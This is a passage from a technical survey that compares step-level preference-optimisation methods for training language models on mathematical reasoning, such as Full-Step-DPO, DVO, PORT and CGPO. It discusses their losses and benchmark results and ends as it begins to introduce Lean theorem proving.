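Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) proposed Full-Step-DPO in response to Step-DPO. They object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and its replacement, and that it relies on people or GPT-4 to find the error. They also argue that Step-DPO is not a new loss and "resembles more of a data construction method".

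The last point is accurate, since Step-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss. The complaint about discarded steps also has some support, because Self-Explore did better when the preferred text ran to the end of the solution. But Step-DPO compares two steps that share a prefix, so the correct opening lines cancel exactly in the loss. Full-Step-DPO gives up this advantage by pairing independent solutions, and relies on the PRM to keep correct lines from being penalised.

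### The weighted gradient

Xu and colleagues start from the gradient of the DPO loss, which gives the direction of each update. With $\rho$ as the log-ratio of an answer, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l) - \beta\rho(y_w)\big)$$

The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its steps, so each gradient in the brackets is a sum too. Ordinary DPO counts every step once. Full-Step-DPO multiplies the term for step $i$ by a weight $\alpha_i$:

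$$-\beta\, w\left[\sum_i \alpha_i^w\, \nabla \log \pi(s_i^w \mid x, s_{1:i-1}^w) - \sum_i \alpha_i^l\, \nabla \log \pi(s_i^l \mid x, s_{1:i-1}^l)\right]$$

The weights come from the PRM's scores $r_i$, which lie between 0 and 1, through a softmax:

$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i^w}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j^w}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i^l}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j^l}}$$

Training increases the probability of steps in the preferred solution, most strongly for those with high scores, and decreases the probability of steps in the rejected solution, most strongly for those with low scores. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the scores affect this weighting.

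Suppose a rejected solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value Xu and colleagues use, the weights are about 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42. The two good steps still receive 58% of the downward push, compared with 67% if all steps counted equally. In a correct solution with the same scores, the doubtful third step would still receive 26% of the upward push.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the correction is always this mild. Scores differ by at most 1, so no step can weigh more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as much as another in the same solution. With $\gamma = 5$, the bad step in the example would get 95% of the weight. But in tests on one model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too high or too low.

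Xu and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to whole-answer DPO when $\gamma$ approaches 0, but this is true only up to a factor, because the weights in each solution add up to 1. In a solution with $K$ steps, each weight approaches $1/K$, whereas ordinary DPO gives each step a weight of 1. If the preferred solution has four steps and the rejected one has eight, ordinary DPO pushes down twice as many steps as it pushes up. Full-Step-DPO gives both solutions the same total weight, so it also corrects for the number of steps, whatever the PRM's scores.

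The paper defines its "step-wise DPO loss" only through this gradient. The factor $w$ still uses the unweighted log-ratios, so when the weights are unequal there is generally no loss function with exactly this gradient. Full-Step-DPO is more precisely a modified update rule.

### What the reward model can know about a step

To train the PRM, Xu and colleagues generated 32 solutions to each problem with Qwen2-7B-SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned. They labelled every step in a solution 1 if the solution's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then trained the same model, with an added output layer, to predict these labels.

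This labels all six lines of the baker's failed solution as wrong, including the three correct ones. The PRM can still learn something about single steps, because the rest of a solution is one rollout from each of its steps. If "there are 60 rolls" begins many solutions and 55% of them succeed, the best-fitting prediction is 0.55, which is the step value. The labels are therefore very noisy estimates of step values. Few solutions share the same text, so the PRM has to generalise between similar openings.

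Xu and colleagues tested whether more rollouts per step would help. They used PRMs trained with different numbers of rollouts to choose among 15 solutions from a trained Mistral model. With their low-compute labels, the chosen solutions scored 85.3% on GSM8K and 34.2% on MATH. Extra rollouts took much more computation and changed these results by only about one point. The test shows that the PRM can rank complete solutions, but it is weaker evidence that the PRM can tell which step is at fault, which the weights require.

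Judging by one of the paper's examples, a step's score seems to predict whether the solution will reach the right answer more than whether the step itself is correct. Mike spends $118.54 on speakers and $106.33 on tyres, and decides against buying three CDs at $4.58 each. The question asks how much he spent on car parts. Three models each calculate in their second step that the CDs would have cost $13.74. Two of them later add this amount to the total, and their second steps score 0.36 and 0.30. The third leaves it out, and its second step scores 0.74. The third model's wording, that Mike "would have spent" the money, makes the right answer more likely.

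Weighting steps by their values would be awkward even if the values were predicted perfectly. In the earlier table for the baker's faulty solution, the values of the six lines were 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the wrong line 4 would get a weight of 0.185, and line 6, a valid subtraction, would get 0.194. The value stays low after an error, so every later line looks as bad as the error. Advantages would single out line 4, where the value drops from 0.60 to 0.10.

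### Results on four models

Xu and colleagues used the problems from the Step-DPO dataset without GPT-4's step labels. From 32 solutions to each problem, they took the four correct ones with the highest average PRM score and the four wrong ones with the lowest. Pairing each correct solution with each wrong one gives 16 pairs per problem. They trained for one pass with $\beta = 0.05$.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Whole-answer DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
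|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| | GSM8K | 77.7% | 70.7% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | MATH | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| | GSM8K | 78.5% | 62.3% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, 7B | MATH | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| | GSM8K | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
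| | GSM8K | 88.3% | 27.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

Full-Step-DPO improved every model on both tests. On MATH, it beat Step-DPO by 1.6 and 3.2 points for the two weaker models, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 points (15 and 25 of 5,000 problems) for the two stronger ones.

The evaluation also included two harder tests from outside the training material. GaoKao2023 has 385 translated problems from the Chinese university entrance examination, and OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics.

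| Starting model | Test | Before training | Whole-answer DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GaoKao2023 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| | OCWCourses | 10.7% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | GaoKao2023 | 20.5% | 11.7% | 19.7% | 22.1% |
| | OCWCourses | 12.5% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, 7B | GaoKao2023 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
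| | OCWCourses | 19.1% | 18.4% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | GaoKao2023 | 33.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| | OCWCourses | 15.8% | 8.1% | 15.8% | 18.4% |

Most of these differences are small. Qwen2-7B-SFT's 2.6-point gain on OCWCourses amounts to seven problems, and its half-point gain on GaoKao2023 amounts to two. The consistency of the gains is more convincing than their size, since Full-Step-DPO scored higher than Step-DPO in all 16 comparisons in the two tables.

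It is much less clear that the PRM's weights produced this lead. Full-Step-DPO trained on up to 16 pairs of complete solutions per problem, while Step-DPO had 10,795 pairs of single steps in total. The Step-DPO pairs also seem to come from a Qwen model, which may have put the Mistral and Llama models at a disadvantage. Only the experiment with $\gamma$ changes the weights and keeps everything else fixed.

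### A second test of Step-DPO

The same tables include an independent test of Step-DPO. On MATH, it gained 0.7, 1.2 and 1.0 points on three models and lost 0.8 points on the fourth, Llama-3-8B-SFT. On GSM8K, it gained between 0.1 and 1.9 points. On the two harder tests, it lowered the score in five of eight cases.

For DeepSeekMath and Qwen2, Xu and colleagues tested the trained models released by Lai and colleagues. The scores they measured are about one point lower than the published ones, both before and after training, so the gains on MATH are identical. For Mistral and Llama, they ran the training themselves with the public code and data. The model whose score fell, Llama, is therefore one that Lai and colleagues had not tried at this size, and it was trained on pairs that it probably did not generate. Step-DPO's small gains on MATH hold up for the original 7-billion-parameter models,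 but they do not reliably transfer to other models or harder problems.

### The collapse of whole-answer DPO

Whole-answer DPO reduced Qwen2-7B-SFT's accuracy on MATH from 53.9% to 20.0%. The paper's table lists this as a drop of 23.9 points, but the difference is 33.9. The model's accuracy on simple addition and subtraction problems also fell, from 92.7% to 25.6%, so it had broken down more generally.

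Lai and colleagues had trained the same model with whole-answer DPO and measured a small gain, from 54.8% to 55.0%. The two runs probably differed in several ways. Xu and colleagues list only one set of training settings, with $\beta = 0.05$, while Lai and colleagues used 0.4 for Step-DPO at this size. If each team used the same value for whole-answer DPO, the gap between the log-ratios had to be eight times as wide in Xu and colleagues' run to reach the same loss. The amount of training may also have differed. Lai and colleagues used 5,000 pairs, which is about 310 updates at their usual settings. Sixteen pairs for each problem in the Step-DPO dataset could amount to about 2,700 updates.

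Whole-answer DPO can therefore collapse under some settings, but Lai and colleagues' result shows that it does not always do so. The collapse is also a poor measure of what the PRM contributes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, Full-Step-DPO weights the steps of a solution almost equally, yet it reached 55.4% where whole-answer DPO reached 20.0%. This large gap is more likely to come from the correction for the number of steps, or from an unreported difference between the runs, than from weights that vary by a factor of 1.65 at most.

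### When the preferred text loses probability too

The collapse may happen because DPO's loss can fall while both texts become less likely. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Pal and colleagues (2024) showed by analysis and experiment that DPO's average update often lowers the probability of the preferred text. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement.

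An update meant to raise the probability of the preferred text can lower it, because the preferred and rejected texts share the network's parameters and lowering one can lower the other. For example, a model might place possible replies on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference, (−1) − (−2) = +1. An update of size 1 then changes the log-score of "Yes" by +2, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. "No" has gained relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But if the replies began with probabilities of 5%, 85% and 10%, "No" has fallen to 45% and "Yes" has risen to 53%.

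Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, training each on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In other cases the probability shifted to harmless variants, such as "yes" in place of "Yes".

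For longer texts, their analysis predicts that the preferred text loses the most probability when the model's internal representations of the two texts are similar. They confirmed this by training on subsets of pairs sorted by similarity. The preferred texts lost the most probability in the most similar subset and gained probability in the least similar one. Pal and colleagues had suggested the number of differing characters or words as an indicator, but it did not predict the effect.

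There is also a more general argument, which *MaPPO* attributes to a later paper by Rafailov and colleagues (2024). Averaged over text that the reference model writes, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big) \le 0$$

Any change to the model makes this average negative. If the preferred texts are typical of what the reference model writes, they must lose probability on average. The argument is weaker if they are only the correct half of its solutions, because the average is also negative when correct solutions have log-ratios of +0.5 and wrong ones have log-ratios of −1.5.

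Displacement is often harmless in conversation, where many answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that in mathematics only a few responses are correct, so probability lost by a correct solution can easily shift to wrong ones. Several earlier papers it cites found that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning.

The damage can appear late in training. In the experiments of *3D-Properties*, the preferred text first gained probability and the rejected text lost it. Later both declined, and the probability moved to text outside the pair. *InfoPO* (2025) traces the decline to the rejected text's share of the gradient, which grows very large as that text's probability approaches zero and lowers the probability of any tokens the two texts have in common. A run with many updates and a small $\beta$ can easily go far enough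 for this to happen. However, Xu and colleagues do not report the probabilities in their collapsed model, so displacement is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

A common remedy is to add a loss term that directly rewards the model for the preferred text. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), both probabilities went to zero under ordinary DPO, and adding such a term prevented this. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a similar term largely suppressed the decline. Razin and colleagues found that removing the most similar pairs worked better when training models to refuse unsafe requests. Without either remedy, DPO on pairs that often consisted of two refusals lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

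Step-DPO did not collapse on any of the four models, although the similarity argument suggests that step pairs should cause more displacement than whole answers. A correct and a faulty version of line 4, for example, may differ by one number. Step-DPO's texts are much shorter, and it probably used fewer updates and a larger $\beta$, any of which could limit displacement. An experiment that tracked the probability of correct steps under matched settings could distinguish between these explanations.

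A wider gap between implied rewards can go along with worse reasoning. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a study by Pollanen (2026) in which a LLaMA model's gap and its reasoning ability moved in opposite directions as $\beta$ varied, with a correlation of −0.91 on logic tasks.

### Direct Value Optimization: targets without pairs

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, avoid the gap altogether. Their method, DVO, gives every step a numerical target and needs no rejected partner for it. Let $V_k$ be the value of the partial solution after step $k$, and let $r_k$ be the reward for the final answer, which is zero for all earlier steps. The loss for one step is

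$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\beta\,\rho(s_k) - \big[r_k + V_k - V_{k-1}\big]\Big)^2$$

The expression in square brackets is the step's advantage. The loss is zero when the log-ratio equals the advantage divided by $\beta$, and it rises as the log-ratio moves away from that value in either direction. At zero loss, the policy has the same exponential form, $e^{A/\beta}$, as the optimal policy in Setlur and colleagues' theorem, but DVO fits this form directly.

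In the baker example, the value before line 4 is 0.6. It rises to 0.7 after the correct line and falls to 0.1 after the faulty one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Zhang and colleagues use, the target log-ratios are +1 and −5. The model should therefore write the correct line 2.7 times more often and the faulty line about 150 times less often.

The second target is impossible, because the model already writes the correct line five times out of six. The derivation avoids this by using a "soft" value, which would be about 0.68 before line 4 and makes the new probabilities add up to one. In practice, the tree search that supplies the values computes ordinary averages, so the targets can contradict each other, in which case training can only fit them approximately.

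Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing tree search with a value model. They trained it to predict from every step whether the final answer would be correct, much as Xu and colleagues trained their PRM, and it gave worse results than tree search. This adds to the doubt about how accurately such a model can score single steps.

The main experiments used three rounds of search and training, with 10,000 problems per round.

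| Starting model | Test | Before training | Whole-answer DPO | Step-DPO | DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | MATH | 44.4% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 47.6% |
| | GSM8K | 81.4% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 22.5% | 22.3% | 23.3% | 26.5% |
| | GSM8K | 74.6% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MATH | 34.9% | 32.6% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| | GSM8K | 85.4% | 82.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% |

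"Step-DPO" here means training on step pairs chosen by their values in the search tree, without GPT-4. DVO scores 1.9 to 3.6 points higher on MATH, but the comparison is uneven because DVO's scores come after three rounds with new data each time, while the other methods trained only on data from the first round.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison on commonsense questions is fairer because they ran DVO for only one round, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The difference between DVO and step pairs ranged from −0.3 to +2.0 points over four tests, so some of DVO's lead in mathematics may come from the extra rounds.

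DVO seems to prevent displacement. The implied reward of correct solutions rose steadily during DVO, whereas during whole-answer DPO it fell even as the gap between correct and wrong solutions grew. DVO did better with a target for each step than with one target for the whole solution, but both versions outperformed DPO.

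## Pairs from inserted errors and points of low confidence

Step-DPO and per-step DPO take a wrong solution and search for the step that made it wrong. The search needs a capable judge or many rollouts, and either can misidentify the step. Other methods instead start from a correct solution and introduce an error at a chosen point, so the steps before that point are already known to be correct.

### Step-Controlled DPO

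*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces errors into the solution by raising the sampling temperature. A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the wrong token's probability to 17%.

Very unlikely tokens gain the most from a higher sampling temperature. A token that is 10,000 times less likely than the top choice at a temperature of 1 is only about 720 times less likely at 1.4. When the team kept the temperature high throughout, the text could degenerate into garbled strings, which contain no reasoning mistake to learn from, so they start the temperature at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each new step, up to 1.4.

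The model generates continuations of a correct solution from a randomly chosen step until one ends in a wrong answer. That continuation becomes the rejected text, and the rest of the correct solution becomes the preferred text. The team mixes these pairs with ordinary whole-answer pairs.

The method sets the earliest point where the error can occur, but not exactly where it occurs. For example, if the model keeps lines 1 to 3 of the baker's solution, the new continuation may get line 4 right and go wrong in line 6, but training still penalises line 4.

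To rule out an effect of extra data, Lu, Zhou and colleagues also trained on a larger set of whole-answer pairs, about as many as Step-Controlled DPO used in total. They tested one model that reasons in plain text and two that mix text with Python code.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Whole-answer DPO | Whole-answer DPO, more pairs | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B (text) | MATH | 28.2% | 28.7% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
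| | GSM8K | 77.7% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by the team (code) | MATH | 43.2% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| | GSM8K | 76.8% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B (code) | MATH | 39.3% | 42.9% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| | GSM8K | 78.1% | 79.2% | 78.3% | 80.4% |

For chain-of-thought solutions, the lead over whole-answer DPO with equal data is within the noise, at 0.3 points on each test (15 problems on MATH and four on GSM8K). The team's own code model has a 2.0-point lead on MATH, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. MathCoder's lead is 2.2 points, mostly because additional whole-answer pairs made that model worse. The chain-of-thought model was trained with $\beta = 0.5$ and the code models with 0.1, so the format of the solutions may not explain why the code models had larger leads. On a 20-billion-parameter model that used code,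 the lead shrank to 0.6 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K.

### Reasoning Paths Optimization

Raising the temperature makes mistakes more frequent, but some are mistakes the model would seldom make in normal use. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Paths Optimization*, leave the temperature at 0.5 and rely on the model's ordinary mistakes. The model first writes a correct reference solution. It then samples up to ten branches from the start of each step, stopping once it has one that reaches the right answer and one that does not. These two branches form a pair, so a five-step solution yields five pairs.

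The team drops a problem if any of its steps fails to produce both successful and failed branches. If a model succeeds nine times in ten from a given step, all ten branches will succeed 35% of the time. With four such steps, only about 18% of problems would survive, so the data is skewed towards problems whose outcome stays uncertain to the end.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \, \operatorname*{avg}_{k} \, \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(b_k^+)}{\mathrm{odds}(b_k^-)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(b) = \frac{\pi(b)}{1-\pi(b)}$$

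The first term trains the model to imitate the reference solution. The second compares the right branch $b_k^+$ with the wrong branch $b_k^-$ at each step, given the preceding reference steps. The odds replace DPO's ratio to a reference model, as in the earlier method ORPO.

With Llama-3-8B, the team compared different losses with and without branching:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and mathematics) |
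|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer DPO | 58.5% | 19.6% | 47.7% |
| Whole-answer ORPO | 61.7% | 21.3% | 50.4% |
| Branches with the DPO loss | 60.7% | 21.4% | 52.8% |
| Branches with the odds loss | 64.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% |

ORPO is a fairer comparison than whole-answer DPO because it also has an imitation term. Branching scores higher than ORPO by 2.5 points on GSM8K, 0.9 on MATH and 2.4 on MMLU, but it also trains on several pairs per problem, while ORPO trains on one. Using three reference solutions instead of one raised GSM8K accuracy to 65.2%. Accuracy on MATH fell when $\lambda$ was very low or very high, so training needed both terms.

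### PORT: changing the digits

The easiest way to produce a wrong step is to change the numbers in a correct one. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2025) does this with the human-written solutions in the GSM8K training set. Each line becomes a preferred step, with the problem and the earlier lines as the prefix. A script replaces every digit in the line with a random one to make the rejected step.

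One of their examples starts from a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May:

- Preferred: Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May.
- Rejected: Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May.

The script replaced the digits in 48/2 = 24 to give 32/4 = 19. The label is almost certainly correct, and the script produces it automatically. But a model would hardly ever write this line, because 32 appears nowhere in the problem. It might instead write 48/2 = 26, or multiply where it should divide. The script leaves both 48 and 2 intact only once in a thousand attempts, so nearly all its errors introduce numbers that have no source in the problem.

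Even so, training on the pairs improved accuracy. Lahlou and colleagues trained Falcon2-11B, an open model, first by imitation and then with DPO. On GSM8K it scored 54.7% before this training, 55.4% after imitation and 58.9% after DPO on corrupted digits. Using three corrupted versions of each line raised this to 59.3%. The paper's main reported gain of 8.47% is a relative increase over the starting model, equal to 4.6 percentage points. On AQuA, which has 254 test questions, the same training on GSM8K lines raised the model's score from 31.5% to 35.0%, and training on AQuA's own solutions raised it to 37.4%.

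Mistral-7B improved similarly, from 39.1% after imitation to 42.7%. However, the team tuned the DPO settings on the GSM8K test set, which probably inflates these scores somewhat.

The second scheme in *PORT* uses a weaker model to generate the next step, which becomes the rejected item. These errors should be more natural, but training on them gave worse results. With Llama-7B as the weak model, Falcon2-11B scored 54.5%, below the 55.4% it had reached by imitation alone, probably because a weak model's step is often right. For the first line of Natalia's problem, the weak model wrote that she sold "half as many clips in May, which is 24 clips", a correct statement that the method would have trained the stronger model to avoid. Corrupting the digits in the weak model's steps as well raised the score to 56.1%, so in this experiment correct labels mattered more than natural errors.

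Lahlou and colleagues also tried extending the preferred and rejected texts to the end of the solution. In the rejected text, the original later lines followed the corrupted line. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Self-Explore had performed better with a longer preferred text, but it kept the rejected text short, whereas the extended rejected text in this test included correct lines.

### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

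Real errors are often small. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, had GPT-4o classify the first error in each of Qwen2-7B's wrong MATH solutions. About 60% of these errors were miscalculations, and about 75% were either miscalculations or slips such as wrong substitutions and dropped terms. A manual check of 50 cases confirmed GPT-4o's classification in 46. Errors in numbers are therefore the right target, though random digits imitate them only crudely.

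Their method, RISE, tries to make the imitation closer. The model edits about ten tokens in each step of its own correct solution, following an instruction such as "replace a number" or "delete a term". Training uses the Step-DPO loss on the edited steps and ordinary DPO on complete solutions. Because the two versions of a step are nearly identical, the team adds an imitation term that applies when the trained model gives the preferred text a lower probability than the reference model does.

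Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. It still reached about 58% when either the edited steps or the complete solutions were removed, so most of the gain doesn't depend on artificial errors. Adding these errors to whole-answer DPO raised accuracy by 1.8 points for this model and 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Whole-answer DPO alone gained about six points here, compared with 0.4 in Lin's test of the same model. The gap between these two baselines is several times larger than most differences between methods in this field.

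Matching the frequency of real errors didn't help either. A set of edits made up mostly of miscalculations, the most common real error, scored 59.0%, compared with 59.9% for a random mixture.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions with an inserted error, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. For multiplication, they modelled the inserted errors on errors that trained models had made. Of 100 real errors per model, 95 to 99 appeared word for word among 10,000 samples from their error generator.

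Despite this coverage, the skill transferred badly from inserted errors to real ones. In multiplication, the Gemma-3 model noticed 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of the errors that an ordinary fine-tuned copy had made. Qwen2.5 did best and noticed 78% of these real errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. When it failed to correct a real error, it often repeated the original mistake.

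Wu and colleagues conclude that how easy an error is to detect depends on its context. A random error is easy to detect because it usually contradicts the model's prediction, whereas a real error occurs exactly where the model predicts the wrong number.

Their experiment used imitation and tested self-correction, so we can't directly predict from it what DPO will do. But DPO has a similar problem. If the model writes the faulty line 4 of the baker's solution one time in six, making that line ten times less likely frees 15% of the probability for better lines. If a corrupted line has a probability of one in a million, the same reduction frees almost nothing. The model can then improve only by learning something general from the pair, such as to copy numbers from the problem and check sums. The gains in *PORT* suggest that the model learns some of this.

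### MDPO: three levels of pairs

Step-Controlled DPO and RISE both combine pairs of steps with pairs of complete solutions. Lin's MDPO adds a level in between, although it needs rollouts and GPT-4 to find the errors:

- Solution pairs are the usual pairs of whole-answer DPO.
- Inference pairs start where the share of failed rollouts rises from one step to the next, and the preferred text continues to the right answer.
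- Step pairs contrast a miscalculated step with its correction. GPT-4 finds the mistake and corrects it, partly on problems that Lin made harder by inserting more complex numbers.

With only a few rollouts per step, the share of failures will often rise by chance, so some inference pairs probably start at correct steps.

All three levels use one loss, adapted from a method called SimPO. With $p$ as the problem plus any earlier steps and $|y|$ as the length of a text in tokens, it is

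$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid p) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid p) - \gamma\right)$$

Lin's loss targets the model's actual ranking of the two texts by comparing their average log-probabilities per token, without a reference model. The margin $\gamma$ pushes the preferred text's average clearly above the rejected text's. DPO only rewards the preferred text's gain relative to the reference model, so the rejected text can remain more likely.

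Lin added the levels one at a time on GSM8K. Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 81.7% to 82.5% with solution pairs, to 83.2% when inference pairs were added, and to 83.4% with all three levels. The solution pairs added 0.8 points and the inference pairs 0.7, about ten problems each, though Lin credits the inference pairs with the largest contribution.

Step pairs helped more when the arithmetic was harder. On GSM-HARD, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, step pairs alone raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for Step-DPO. Some of those pairs came from problems with similarly awkward numbers, so the gain may come more from practice with such numbers than from the size of the unit being compared.

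### Where a step begins

All these methods cut the text where a person would, at a numbered line, the end of a sentence or a block of code. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, cut it where the model is unsure. Their method is called CGPO. The confidence of a token is the probability the model gave it when sampling:

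$$c_t = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A new step begins at every token whose confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. In the main mathematics experiments, $\tau$ is the level below which 2% of tokens fall, so a step averages about 50 tokens and can begin in the middle of a sentence. CGPO builds one pair from each sampled solution:

1. It finds the token with the lowest confidence and keeps the text before it as the prefix.
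2. It takes the eight most likely tokens for that position.
3. A reward model scores each of them, and the best and the worst become the first tokens of the preferred and rejected texts.
4. The policy continues from each until its confidence drops below $\tau$ or the solution ends.

Suppose the model writes line 4 of the baker's solution with these confidences, and $\tau$ is 0.30:

| Token | The | buns | bring | in | 40 | × | 2 | = | 80 |
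|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

If 0.22 is the lowest confidence value in the whole solution, the prefix ends with "40 ×". The reward model might rate 3 highest and 2 lowest among the candidates. The preferred text then begins "3 = 120 dollars" and the rejected text begins "2 = 80 dollars". Cutting the solution within a step addresses the problem of credit assignment inside that step, which Step-DPO leaves open.

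The case for cutting solutions where confidence is low is based on a small pilot study of 200 wrong solutions, in which the first error came after the least confident token 75% of the time. Lu, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that confusion precedes mistakes. But if first errors tend to come late in a solution, a randomly chosen token would usually precede them too, and the paper gives no such baseline. Low confidence can also mean that several wordings are equally good. Conjunctions make up 9.2% of the least confident tokens and 4.0% of all tokens. For numbers, the shares are 18.0% and 17.4%, so low confidence is hardly more common at numbers than elsewhere.

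The team compared CGPO with Step-DPO on seven models, using 10,795 pairs for each method. The scores are averages, and for two of the models the team used a 500-problem version of MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 57.3% |
| Whole-answer DPO on Step-DPO's data | 84.0% | 57.3% |
| Whole-answer DPO on CGPO's data | 84.6% | 57.8% |
| Step-DPO | 84.5% | 57.9% |
| CGPO | 85.8% | 58.5% |

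CGPO scored higher than Step-DPO in all 14 comparisons, though its lead on the full MATH test was never more than half a point. CGPO does not need numbered lines, so it also works on programs, where Lu, Zhou and colleagues found Step-Controlled DPO not very effective. It raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score from 19.3% to 20.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 12.7% to 13.6% on a set of LeetCode problems.

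CGPO and Step-DPO differ in their training pairs as well as their step boundaries. CGPO's pairs come from the model being trained and are labelled by a reward model, while Step-DPO uses a fixed public set. To test the effect of the boundaries alone, the team divided Step-DPO's existing data again at points of low confidence and retrained two models. Neither model improved. Llama-3-8B stayed at 40.2% on MATH and fell from 84.8% to 84.4% on GSM8K, while Qwen2-7B fell from 54.6% to 54.5% on MATH and from 88.4% to 88.1% on GSM8K.

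The reward model, by contrast, made a clear difference. When the team replaced the reward model's choice with the most and least likely of the eight tokens, the gain on MATH shrank from 1.4 to 0.2 points for Llama and from 0.8 to 0.2 for Qwen2. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the improvement comes mainly from exploring unusual paths.

There is therefore fairly direct evidence that boundaries are not important, though it comes from only two models. It is less clear whether realistic errors matter, because *PORT*'s more natural errors also had worse labels. A cleaner test would keep the prefixes and preferred steps fixed and vary only the rejected step, using either the model's own verified mistake or an artificial one.

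## Theorem proving, where software checks each step

In ordinary mathematical writing, finding a wrong step takes a capable judge or many rollouts, and neither method is fully reliable. A formal proof is a kind of program, and software checks each step by fixed rules. Three projects from 2025, BFS-Prover, LeanListener and CuDIP, used these checks to train language models on single steps. All three use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a large community library of formal mathematics, Mathlib.

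### States, goals and tactics

Here is a Lean theorem with a two-line proof. It states that if a natural number $a$ equals $2b$, then $a + b$ equals $3b$.

```
theorem triple (a b : ℕ) (h : a = 2 * b) : a + b = 3 * b := by
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first line is the statement, and `h` is the name of the assumption. The other two lines are tactics, commands that each carry out one piece of the argument. Before the first tactic, Lean displays this proof state:

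```
a b : ℕ
h : a = 2 * b
⊢ a + b = 3 * b
```

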